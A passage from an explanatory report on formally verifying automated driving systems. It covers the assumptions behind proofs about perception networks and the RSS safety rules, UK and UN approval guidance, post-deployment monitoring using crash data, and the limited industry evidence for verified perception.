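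| Other road users make only the listed movements | A guarantee that needs no probabilities for their choices | A child runs faster than the limit | Compare the list with recorded movements at the site |
| The sensor model includes every real reading | A proof covering all modelled positions | A shiny wall returns no lidar signal | Take readings at independently measured positions and look for any outside the model |
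| Values inside the network stay within recorded ranges | A proof that skips the early layers | An unfamiliar scene produces new values | Inspect the monitor's warnings, and test whether it catches known unfamiliar scenes |
| Errors in successive frames are independent | Very small failure rates by multiplication | Glare or fog lasts for many frames | Use video to count how often one miss follows another |
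| Future drives resemble the calibration drives | An error bound for a network of any size | The car enters a new town or gets a new controller | Test the bound on later drives, with separate results for each condition |
| Perception is correct within a stated margin | A short proof of the driving rule | The network misses a vehicle entirely | Compare its output with an independent sensor, counting misses separately |
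| The network is the one in the proof | Use of the old result | An update changes the weights | Match a digital fingerprint of the installed file with that of the verified one |

Matching a fingerprint takes seconds, but collecting representative drives may take months. Some checks also need information that only a supplier has. The United Kingdom and its Vehicle Certification Agency have begun to consider approving automated driving systems separately from the cars that use them. According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of their October 2026 paper, this is expected to avoid repeated assessments, but companies might withhold information and legal responsibility could be unclear. With an explicit error limit, both companies would at least know what the perception supplier has promised.

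Assessors don't yet have complete instructions for applying the UN rules. According to another British paper from the autumn of 2026, some requirements in Regulation No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. A guidance document dated 13 November 2026 is meant to help authorities and manufacturers apply the rules consistently. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers test environments, the structure of a safety case and monitoring after deployment.

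Manufacturers can keep testing an assumption by monitoring cars after they go on sale. The European Commission tried simple warning measures on records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large study of everyday driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, which means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the time. Chance alone would give 50 per cent. A manufacturer using RSS could record every time the gap fell below the required distance. But if the car's perception was wrong, its record of the gap would be wrong too, so some vehicles would need a second way of measuring it.

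### What companies have put to use

Companies already use formal methods on the conventional software in cars. For example, the program Astrée can prove that C code is free of errors such as division by zero. AbsInt, which develops Astrée, lists Bosch Automotive Steering as a user. These proofs concern ordinary code, where errors are exactly defined.

RSS is also used outside research. Mobileye says it builds the rules into its driving systems, Intel has released an open-source version, and Baidu announced in 2018 that it would adopt RSS in its Apollo driving project. This is evidence that companies use mathematically defined safety rules, but not that anyone has proved the complete software around those rules correct or that the percepts the rules receive are accurate.

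There is much less public evidence for perception networks. Audi took part in the studies of motorway steering and automated parking, and Boeing supplied the experimental taxiing system, but these were research projects. No manufacturer appears to have published a closed-loop proof that includes the perception network of a production car, or to have announced that an authority accepted such a proof in a safety case. Manufacturers usually keep the details of their safety cases confidential, so unpublished examples may exist.
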